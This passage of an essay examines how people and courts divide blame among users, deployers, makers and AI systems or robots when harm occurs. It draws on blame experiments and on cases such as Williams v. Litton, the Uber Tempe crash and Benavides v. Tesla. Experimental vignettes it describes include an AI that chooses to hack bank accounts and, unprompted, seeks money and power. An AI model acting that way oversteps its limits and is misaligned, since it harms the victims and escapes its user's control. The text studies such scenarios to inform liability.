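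Recent work also shows that a machine can attract heavy blame without a body. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants blamed an AI that chose to hack bank accounts more than they blamed its user, and in one experiment a fifth of participants' explanations mentioned the AI's autonomy. The experiments did not include a robot for comparison, so participants might have blamed a robot that physically stole cash even more.

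Studies of automated driving give reason to doubt that one general rule describes how people blame machines. Nguyen and colleagues note that in one study people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both had made mistakes, while in another people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

A body may help people decide which agent made a mistake, even if it does not affect how much they blame that agent. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), two characters, Ping and Pong, shared a single robot. When the characters divided the body between them, 8 of 12 participants attributed a sorting mistake to Pong alone. When the characters shared the whole body, 8 of 12 attributed it to both. The groups were tiny, nobody got hurt, and a second task showed no reliable difference. Software often combines the work of several companies, and a user who gets bad advice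 has no physical movement to show which company's part made the mistake.

### The missing experiment

The machines in Malle's stories all kill at a distance, with a switch, a chute or a missile. In the mine story, the mechanical robot uses its body only to do what the AI can do without one. These stories are a poor test of whether a body affects blame, because a body seems most likely to matter when the machine uses it to hurt someone.

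*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a test. In it, 195 students read the switch dilemma and another 194 read the footbridge dilemma, with either a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" as the agent. In the switch dilemma, students blamed the program more than the worker (44.0 against 31.6), whether or not the agent diverted the trolley. In the footbridge dilemma, their judgements depended on whether the agent pushed the man, and whether the agent was human made no reliable difference. A third experiment, in which each student read both dilemmas, gave consistent results.

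The experiment cannot separate the effect of contact from the effect of having a body, so it does not show that contact makes people stop caring who or what is pushing. A program can push someone only if it controls some kind of machine, and the label mentioned none. Students may have imagined a robot only in the story with contact, or may not have thought about it. The footbridge story also differs from the switch story in using the man's body as a means.

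A limited search found no experiment that varies both whether a machine has a body and whether it touches the victim. Such an experiment is possible if the version without a robot uses fixed equipment, such as a steel gate that pins a worker when warehouse software fails. In all four versions below, the same software fault breaks a worker's leg, nobody can prevent the injury, and the maker had the same warning from its tests.

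| | Powered machinery pins the worker | A falling load hits the worker |
|---|---|---|
| **Mobile robot** | The robot's arm presses him against a wall | The robot's arm releases a catch and a crate falls |
| **Warehouse program, no robot** | A motorised gate presses him against a wall | The program releases a catch and a crate falls |

None of these versions involves personal force. If participants blamed the maker more in both robot versions, the body would matter even without contact. If they blamed the maker more in both versions with powered machinery, contact or motor force would be the better explanation, and a gate would draw as much blame as an arm. The most interesting result would be extra blame only when the robot's own arm crushes someone, because neither a body nor contact alone could explain that.

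The experiment should ask separately about blame for the machine, its maker and the company that deployed it. It should also let people say that blaming a machine makes no sense, and still analyze their answers about the companies, because leaving those answers out would repeat the problem with the drone. To test the agency explanation, the experiment could tell half of the participants that the machine follows a fixed routine and the other half that it plans its own actions. If participants who were told that both machines follow a fixed routine blamed the robot no more than the other machine, the body would have mattered only as a sign of agency.

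This study would need far more people than the mine experiments, the first of which based each average on about 40 people. If the robot's body raises blame by 0.3 standard deviations, but only with contact, the researchers would need about 350 people for each of the four versions, or 1,400 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that pattern. Describing each machine in two ways, as following a routine or planning for itself, would double that number. The researchers would also have to check that participants think of the gate as equipment run by a program, since some might see a gate that closes on a worker as a robot too.

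## Whether intermediaries draw blame away from makers

In many accidents, someone acts between the maker's work and the injury, such as a nurse who gives the dose that software recommended or a manager who switches off a robot's sensor. Courts have rules on when such an act ends the maker's liability. Ordinary observers may blame the maker less because they can blame someone else, which those rules don't recognise as a reason.

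In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation. Ovation raised the prices, and some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100. Merck kept making the drugs. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, based an experiment on the sale. Some participants read that company X raised the price of a cancer pill from $3 to $9. Others read that X sold the rights to company Y, which raised the price to $15. Participants rated X's behaviour as more unethical when X raised the price itself (6.85 against 5.05 on a scale from 1 to 10), although patients paid more after the sale. People who saw both versions side by side instead judged the sale to be worse. Stories about a toxic building site and a polluting power station produced the same reversal.

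The lower rating for the sale might be reasonable, because X may not have known what Y would do. Paharia and colleagues therefore kept the final price at $9 and varied what X knew and controlled. In one group, 518 people each read one version, and in another, 43 people rated all four.

| What company X did | Rating when seen alone | Rating when seen with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
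| Sold the rights to Y, which raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights, knowing that Y would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired Y to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

In the last version, Y is merely X's instrument, as X fixes the price by contract and gains $10 million. People who read only that version still rated X 0.83 points less unethical than a company that raised the price itself (p = 0.03), about half the original gap of 1.60. People who compared all four versions made almost no distinction once X had knowledge or control.

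People who see a single case seem to treat causal directness as more than a rule of thumb for judging foresight and control. This weakens the hope that trials will correct the bias, because a jury usually sees only one case.

Suspicion also reduced the effect. In another experiment, participants who considered whether X had sold the drug to avoid bad press before rating it gave it an average of 5.42, while those who considered this only afterwards gave it 4.40. A company that raised the price itself averaged 6.36. A lawyer could presumably undo some of the benefit of an intermediary by explaining why a company might want one.

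These ratings measure how unethical the conduct seemed, which is closer to wrongness than to blame. Company Y also knew what it was doing and profited from it. A patient who takes the wrong dose on a program's advice doesn't know it is wrong and doesn't profit from it, so the findings may not apply to him.

### Blame as a series of questions

*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) gives two reasons why people might hold someone responsible for carrying out another's decision. The person carrying it out thinks about where, when and how to do it, and also directly causes the outcome. Both are true of the nurse who gives the tenfold dose, yet she may deserve little blame, so these reasons can't be enough to justify blaming someone heavily.

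*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sets out a path model of blame that separates her case from that of a willing accomplice. An observer who notices that something has gone wrong asks whether a particular agent caused it, and then whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, blame depends on the agent's reasons. If it was not, the observer asks whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity), as Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) explained in an earlier version of the model.

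The nurse caused the overdose without intending it, and her training gave her an obligation to check. Whether she had the capacity to prevent it depends on what her screen showed. The same questions apply separately to the software's maker, which could have tested its program. Under the model, blaming the nurse need not reduce the maker's blame. Her involvement reduces it only if it changes an answer about the maker, for example by making the overdose harder to foresee. Paharia and colleagues suggest instead that people may treat blame as a fixed quantity to be divided. If so, the presence of anyone else at the scene would reduce the maker's blame, whatever the maker knew.

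Niemi and Young (2014) replied to the path model in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, arguing that some cases may be exceptions to standard models of blame. This matters for software because the person who acts on a program's output is often the person it hurts.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where responsibility falls on a person who had little control over the system. As EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains, a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. A possible example is the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge the company and later charged the car's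 safety driver.

In the path model's terms, a moral crumple zone is a mistake about capacity. Observers see a person at the controls and overestimate what that person could have done. The term therefore does not apply when the operator could have prevented the accident, even if the company deserves more blame than it gets.

Early driving experiments did not settle whether people blame the human or the machine more. Nguyen and colleagues cite two with opposite results, by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) and by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021). Both came before public chatbots, and neither can be relied on to show how people judge AI systems in 2026.

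### When the machine is in the middle

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies with just under 700 British and American participants. In their bank-hacking story, Henry Brown gives an AI system an instruction, and the AI hacks accounts. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on blame, on how far it caused the loss and on how well it could have foreseen the loss. The ratings did not have to add up to a set total, so the studies could test whether people treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided among the parties.

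Acting through an AI did little to reduce the blame on a user who ordered the crime. Even when Brown, the user, asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, he received about 50 points of blame. In another version, he gave no instruction and only told the AI about his political plans and his wish to fund a campaign. The AI decided by itself to seek money and power, and Brown still received 49 points.

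The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI instructed Brown and he did the hacking. The table gives the average blame in each version.

| Who instructs whom | Instruction to hack: instructor | Instruction to hack: hacker | Request for money only: instructor | Request for money only: hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown instructs the AI | 87 | 47 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI instructs Brown | 57 | 87 | 26 | 94 |

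The bottom row is closer to the case of a chatbot whose user acts on what it tells him. An AI that explicitly told Brown to rob the bank received 30 points less blame than Brown did for giving the same order. A human intermediary therefore reduced the AI's blame much more than an AI intermediary reduced the human's. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the difference, since participants may have seen the AI as bound to obey and the man as able to refuse. But Brown is an adult who knowingly commits a crime, and the AI's blame would presumably fall less if the intermediary were a child, or a patient with no way to check a dose.

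That version includes no company, so it can't show whether the protection extends to the AI's maker. Another study, with 159 people in the final analysis, added the developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI after its own tests showed it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, Brown asked only for money and went out to buy groceries, and the developer had not tested the AI properly.

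| Average blame | Brown ordered the hacking; developer ignored its tests | Brown asked only for money; developer tested too little |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 88 | 36 |
| The AI | 49 | 68 |
| The developer | 78 | 82 |

Participants gave the developer about 80 points of blame in both versions, despite the developer's distance from the theft. Under Glanville Williams's autonomy doctrine, which holds the last person to choose freely responsible, one would expect the developer to get much less blame when Brown deliberately ordered a crime. Participants also thought the developer could foresee the outcome better than Brown (81 versus 71), although Brown had asked for it.

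The user's choice may still affect how much people blame the maker. The developer behaved worse in the version where Brown ordered the hacking, because it knew about the danger. Brown's order may have lowered the developer's blame by as much as that knowledge raised it. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to keep the developer's conduct the same and change only Brown's instruction.

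The developer's presence may also have reduced the user's blame. When Brown asked only for money, his blame fell from 50 in the earlier study to 36 once the story included a careless developer (p = 0.044), even though he had now left the AI unattended. The AI's blame fell by about five points, which was not a reliable change. Carro and Lagnado infer that adding a human actor affects judgements only of the other humans. Their analysis supports this only weakly, because it found no reliable difference between the two drops.

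These ratings are evidence against the idea that people divide a fixed amount of blame. Brown and the AI together received about 123 points before the story included the developer, and the three parties together received 187 afterwards. Participants mostly added blame for the developer and took a little from Brown.

Even so, people can receive less blame for no good reason. In the last study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Brown again asked only for money, and his blame fell to 28, while the model received 70 and the tool 79. Describing the system in more detail should not make his request more innocent. When he ordered the hacking, the extra detail made no reliable difference to his blame (93, compared with 87 when the AI was a single system).

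### A person paired with an AI

Readers of the hacking story know who chose what, but after a real failure, people may know only that a person and a machine worked together and something went wrong. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on that situation, with 1,801 people. A bank employee assessed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or falsifying their financial details, but did not identify who was at fault.

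Participants divided responsibility by moving a slider between the two team members. In the experiment about falsified details, they assigned the employee about 65 of the 100 points when the partner was an AI and 51 when the partner was a colleague. The gap was similar for an ordinary filing error, with 65 points when the partner was an AI and 54 when it was a colleague.

In three of the experiments, some or all participants imagined being the employee. They also accepted more responsibility themselves, by 7 to 10 points, when their imagined partner was an AI. In the experiment where this increase was smallest, they still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

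Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, arguing that people assume an AI works within limits set by others. In the experiment that measured this, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points. However, the researchers did not vary autonomy, and they asked about it after participants had assigned responsibility, so participants may have chosen autonomy ratings that fit their earlier answers. How much of a mind the AI seemed to have did not explain the effect. All four experiments concerned bank loans, and none was preregistered.

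They also argue that an even split would have been rational, since the stories gave no reason to blame either partner. That is debatable, because an employee who works with a machine may have a duty to check its output, whereas two colleagues would have to check each other. The extra responsibility could then reflect a real difference in obligation. But the employee becomes a moral crumple zone if they had no time or information to check the output.

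Participants could not use the slider to blame the bank or the AI's maker, so the experiments cannot show that the employee drew blame away from either. Together with the hacking studies, the experiments suggest that people blame the AI when they learn that it chose the harmful act, and blame the human when they don't know who did what. If that is right, operators are most likely to be blamed just after an accident, before anyone has examined the system's records.

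### Taking the AI off the verdict form

The mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues let participants assign fault to the company that made the AI. The 199 American participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each judged two of four stories in which someone loses $100,000. In every story, a user relies on an AI called GenAIZ, which Z Inc. developed and deployed. Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, Z Inc., the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

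Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault at least once. One of them assigned the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting business files and gave the company no separate share because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". In that person's reasoning, the AI was an intermediary that shielded its maker from blame. Another assigned the AI 35 per cent, but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Participants' tendency to see agency or feelings in everyday AI systems barely predicted how much fault they gave GenAIZ (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11).

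Participants who blamed the AI then had to reassign its share of the blame. Blame leakage occurs when that share moves to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues explain it with three participants who first gave identical percentages for one story, then revised them differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three participants | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
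| Second division, participant P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second division, participant P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second division, participant P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Absolute leakage is the AI's original share minus the deployer's gain. P167 moved all 15 of the AI's points to the deployer, so the leakage is zero. P099 gave the deployer 7 more points, so the leakage is 8, of which 2 went to the victim and 6 to the user. P033 took 10 points away from the deployer, so the leakage is 15 + 10 = 25.

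Proportional leakage uses a different benchmark, which removes the AI's share and divides the others by 0.85 so that they total 100. The victim's 10 becomes 11.8, the deployer's 40 becomes 47.1 and the user's 35 becomes 41.2. P099's answers match these figures after rounding, so they show no proportional leakage. P033 put the deployer at 30 instead of 47.1, a leakage of about 17 points, most of which went to the victim.

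Participants gave the AI some fault in 97 of their usable answers. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73 per cent), going to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 per cent), going to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in 10 and both in 3. The proportional count excludes two answers that gave the AI all of the fault, which left nothing to scale up. Both counts ignore very small changes.

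The two measures reflect different views of who should be responsible for what an AI does. The absolute measure treats the deployer as responsible for everything the AI does, much as an employer is responsible for an employee's careless work. Someone who accepts that view should find 73 per cent alarming. The proportional measure resembles the way American courts usually redistribute the share of a defendant who cannot pay. By that standard, P099 has only removed the AI and has not changed their opinion of anyone else.

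The 27 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that people blame users and victims more when they can't blame the machine. It may still be too high, because some participants may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI. P033 cut the deployer's share by 10 points, and the removal of the AI as an option does not explain that. A control group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the form would have shown how much people's answers change anyway.

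The absolute figures matter to the victim regardless of the jurors' reasoning. If the user had no money and each defendant paid only its own share of the $100,000, the victim would collect $55,000 from the deployer under P167's division, $47,000 under P099's and $30,000 under P033's.

Other research that Nguyen and colleagues cite suggests that ordinary people do not generally excuse makers. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2023) found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Hans (2000) found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals.

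### Why the four stories cannot test directness

Participants blamed the AI much more often in some stories than in others.

| Story | What happened | Answers that blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel. The AI learns it and reproduces passages, which strangers post online. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks the AI to fix his website. It deletes another business's files from their shared server. | 37.1% |
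| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man passes on the AI's diet plan and adds his own advice to fast. His friend, who has a kidney condition, ignores the AI's warning and falls ill. | 9.5% |

The differences in blame may not be an effect of directness. The AI deletes the files itself, while two people make choices between the diet plan and the illness, but the stories also differ in whether the company's product contributed to the harm. The researchers wrote them so that it did only in the manuscript and data-loss cases. The diet plan was safe, and the fasting caused the illness. In the kidnapping story, nobody knew whether the scammer had used the AI's recording or one made with ordinary software. Participants therefore had little reason to blame the AI in the diet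 or kidnapping story, however long the causal chain was.

Blame also doesn't closely follow how directly the AI caused the harm. Participants blamed the AI about as often when strangers extracted passages from the manuscript and posted them as when it deleted files on its own. The stories differ, too, in the kind of injury and in how careless the victim was. All four involve software, so they can't show whether people would blame a robot more. A better test would make the diet plan itself dangerous and vary only whether the AI gives it to the patient or to a friend who passes it on.

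The experiment supports part of the path model. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When these answers ranked one party above another, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if shares were assigned at random. When two parties had identical answers, their shares fell within 10 points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent at random. Obligation and capacity therefore help predict who gets more fault, but leave much of the amount unexplained. Directness could explain some of the rest, but so could the severity of each party's mistake.

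### Making the company cover the user's share

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim can collect everything the defendants owe from any one defendant who is at fault. The victim in P033 bears 25 per cent of the fault and could then collect $75,000 from the deployer instead of $30,000, even if the user had no money.

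The experiment found little sign that people would invent a small amount of fault for an innocent company so that the victim gets paid. In the last part, some participants learned one of four liability rules under which a small change in fault can greatly change who pays. Of their 258 answers, 10 then crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who learned only about proportional rules. Real jurors might be more tempted after a week of watching an injured plaintiff.

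Joint and several liability also depends on jurors finding the company at fault. Before they heard about any liability rule, participants gave the deployer no fault in 93 of 106 answers about the kidnapping and diet stories used to test joint and several liability. The stories were meant to produce that result, but a jury that wrongly overlooked a company's carelessness would also leave the victim unable to use the rule to collect from the company. Nor would the rule help in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim, because every point of fault shifted to the victim reduces what all the defendants owe.

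## How courts assign responsibility when a machine strikes someone

Robert Williams worked at a Ford plant in Michigan where an automated system stored parts on racks and retrieved them. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he went to the third level of the storage area on 26 January 1979 to look into a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him to death. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, which calls him the first person killed by a robot, dates his death a day earlier and says an arm hit him in the head as he retrieved a part.

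Sandra Williams, acting for her husband's estate, sued the division of Litton Systems that had designed and built the storage system, along with three other companies. She alleged that Litton had designed the system carelessly and had not warned workers of the danger. The family said the robot had no sound to warn people it was coming. After deliberating for two and a half hours, the jury ordered Litton to pay $10 million for negligence and for breach of implied warranty, a seller's unwritten promise that its product is fit for use. Litton then settled for less without admitting fault.

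Litton blamed Ford, saying Ford had agreed to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless a lockout was on to stop the machinery from moving. According to Litton, Ford had not sent Williams for training and had let him go in with the lockout off. If so, Ford could have prevented the death at least as easily as Litton could. But Ford was not a defendant in the estate's suit, because Michigan law protected it from one.

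### Why injured workers sue manufacturers

Under American workers' compensation laws, someone hurt at work can usually claim medical costs and part of their lost wages without proving that the employer was careless. In return, the worker generally cannot sue even a careless employer, a limit lawyers call the exclusive remedy rule. States make exceptions, usually narrow, such as for injuries the employer intended. The benefits don't cover pain and suffering and are often much smaller than a jury's award, so a badly injured worker has good reason to look for someone else to sue. After a robot accident, that is usually the company that made or installed the robot.

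Litton tried to recover its money from Ford and lost. In the Michigan Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) held that a manufacturer sued for its own carelessness could pass the cost to the employer only if the employer had expressly agreed to bear it. Ford had promised to take precautions, but not to pay damages if it failed to take them, and both companies should have known about the exclusive remedy rule when they signed their contract. Levin added that the rule stopped Litton from claiming a contribution, a payment from one wrongdoer to another for its share of the damages. Only two justices joined his opinion, while three others agreed only with the result.

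The $10 million award is therefore poor evidence that jurors thought the robot's manufacturer was mostly to blame. Suppose a jury would put 30 per cent of the fault for such a death on the manufacturer and 70 per cent on the employer. The manufacturer would still pay for the whole loss unless the law let the jury set aside a share for the absent employer, in which case the manufacturer would pay 30 per cent and the family would have only the compensation benefits to cover the rest. In England Mr Corr's widow could sue his employer over the machine that injured him, so this pattern comes from the American bargain over workplace injuries, not from how robots hurt people.

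A more recent Michigan case follows the same pattern. Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death* reports that Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, was adjusting machinery in July 2015 when a robot crushed her head. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* explains that her husband sued the companies that made and installed the robots, not her employer, Ventra Ionia. The suit argued that the robot should never have been able to enter the area where she was working, which would make the accident itself proof of a defective design.

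The argument has some force when a robot turns up somewhere it should never be, though someone may have opened a gate or bypassed a sensor. It is weaker still when a machine fails in ordinary use, because a crash alone does not show that the product was defective. A federal judge in New York dismissed a driver's claim that a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of her Tesla (Insurance Journal, 2026). She had offered no expert testimony, which the judge held is necessary for claims about complex software and vehicle controls.

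### The safety driver in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 when an Uber test vehicle hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the automated system failed. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

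The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. To avoid false alarms, it had also programmed that system to wait a second before braking hard. The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of test vehicles as contributing factors.

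A county prosecutor said in 2019 that she saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Herzberg's husband and daughter had settled with Uber within two weeks of her death, so no civil jury divided the fault.

This result doesn't fit the view that the law punishes whoever causes harm most directly. Uber's car hit Herzberg, and by the reasoning in Quinn's train example, a company acts through a machine it keeps running for its own purposes. Vasquez only failed to stop the car, but she was the one who ended up with a criminal record. The rules of proof are a more likely explanation than directness. Criminal negligence in Arizona requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and a prosecutor can show that more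 easily of one person looking at a phone than of a company where many engineers each made part of the decision. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits only partly. Uber had left Vasquez alone with a dull task that people are known to do badly, but an attentive driver could probably have stopped in time.

### Two vehicles and one pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

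Both vehicles had hit the pedestrian, so contact did not show which had caused which injuries and proved less than it had in Williams's case. The Nissan's driver was a but-for cause of everything that followed, and probably a proximate cause too, since being thrown into traffic is an obvious danger of being hit by a car. Cruise could fairly defend its car's initial impact by saying that nobody expects a pedestrian to land in front of a moving car, but that would not excuse the dragging, which began after the car had stopped. Engineers hired for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

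No court ruled on any of this. The woman settled with Cruise for an amount that press reports put at between $8 million and $12 million. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars within weeks. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a criminal case, both for failing to tell the government about the dragging.

### Benavides v Tesla

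*Benavides v Tesla* did go to a jury, and it shows most clearly how the dispute shifts once everyone agrees about the collision. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within a lane and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road at all times. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, and McGee pressed the accelerator to reach 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing near it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

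On this account, it was the Tahoe that struck the victims. Tesla's causation arguments, as the judge summarised them, did not rely on that, and it is hard to see how they could have, because a parked car rammed by another goes where the impact sends it, just as Shepherd's squib went where it was thrown.

Tesla argued that McGee, the driver, was the sole proximate cause of the crash. McGee had told the police that he dropped his phone, looked down and ran a stop sign. He accepted that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on. An expert for the plaintiffs conceded that McGee might also have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot, and that in the last five seconds he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash.

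The plaintiffs replied that McGee's carelessness was a predictable result of Tesla's design. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He could get it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again, and he often did. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere. That night the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian but did not brake or sound an alarm. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to avoid crashes.

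Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She held that an injury can have several proximate causes as long as each contributes substantially, so McGee's admission that he had failed to drive safely did not make him the only cause. She also thought a jury could find that Autopilot had made him complacent. The weakest part of the plaintiffs' case was that nobody could know whether he would have reached for the phone in an ordinary car too. Bloom ruled that they could go to trial without proving for certain that he wouldn't have.

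In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). An item that month on Law360's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2021), put the verdict at $329 million. Most later reports give $243 million, which leaves out McGee's share of the compensation.

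| | Jury's full figure (millions) | What Tesla owes (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's estate | about $59 | $19.5 |
| Compensation for Angulo | about $70 | $23.1 |
| Punitive damages | $200 | $200 |
| Total | about $329 | about $243 |

The Law Reporters note in *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so the total is a poor guide to how much the jury thought Tesla contributed to the crash.

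The result also depended on who was hurt. Most of the people who have died in crashes involving Autopilot were drivers, and Marquette University Law School points out that a driver who sued Tesla and got the same 67–33 split would collect nothing in most states, because those states bar claims by anyone who bears most of the fault. Tesla could therefore avoid paying anything for a driver's death, even if the same defect and division of fault would cost it $243 million when the car hit a bystander.

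### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

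The court could leave the finding of fault in place and still cut the award sharply. After the trial, Tesla (2025) asked for punitive damages to be eliminated or, failing that, capped. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment or else limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that cap were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

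The more important challenge concerns defect and misuse. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla and argues that a reckless driver was at fault for the crash. Under Florida law, a product is defective if it fails the usual test of a reasonable alternative design or is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs said the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies that few cars had these features in 2019, and that the extra braking could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and get hit from behind.

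The Chamber's best argument is that if Tesla is liable for offering Autopilot without those features, offering no driver assistance at all might have been legally safer, even if such systems save lives overall. The worry is real, but the Chamber treats Autopilot as a simple addition to an ordinary car, while the plaintiffs argue that it changed how McGee drove. If it did, it created a risk that an ordinary car does not have, and asking Tesla to guard against that risk seems reasonable. The Chamber also says that McGee "overrode every safety feature", which goes further than the pretrial record. The parties agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree as the car approached the junction, and they disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency brake. The plaintiffs also cited Cadillac's Super Cruise, which by 2019 stopped drivers from using it on unsuitable roads.

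### Delivery robots and humanoids

Starship Technologies faces a simpler version of the same dispute in Tempe. Trudy Perez, 73, was working as a parking attendant at an Arizona State University garage in autumn 2023 when one of the company's delivery robots crossed in front of her. She walked behind it, and it reversed and knocked her down, according to the lawsuit described in KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). According to a police report, the robot drove off and then reversed again. Perez was at work, but Starship was not her employer, so the exclusive remedy rule should not protect the company.

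The robot's video, which Starship gave to the police, may settle whether it hit Perez, but not how badly she was hurt. The officer recorded a cut on her arm, and doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture, so Starship could accept that the robot knocked her over and still contest the fracture. The case may also depend on how the robot was supervised. A lawyer interviewed by KYMA said that Arizona requires a human to monitor each delivery robot remotely and requires at least $100,000 of insurance per robot. Perez's lawyers can ask whether anyone was watching, and neither answer would help Starship much. If an employee was watching, the lawyers can ask whether that person was careless in not stopping the robot, and if nobody was, they can question how the company ran its service.

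Ownership can complicate these claims further. Cortright also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who says a robot struck him and who plans to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company. When one company takes the order and another supplies the machine, each can say the other controlled it, much as Litton and Ford did.

A prominent early lawsuit over humanoid robots came from a former employee rather than an injured person. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, who had been head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, alleged that the company dismissed him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance. If one of its robots ever injured someone in that way, the warning would be important evidence of what the company could foresee, but it would not help establish why the robot moved.

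### How the results fit the two views

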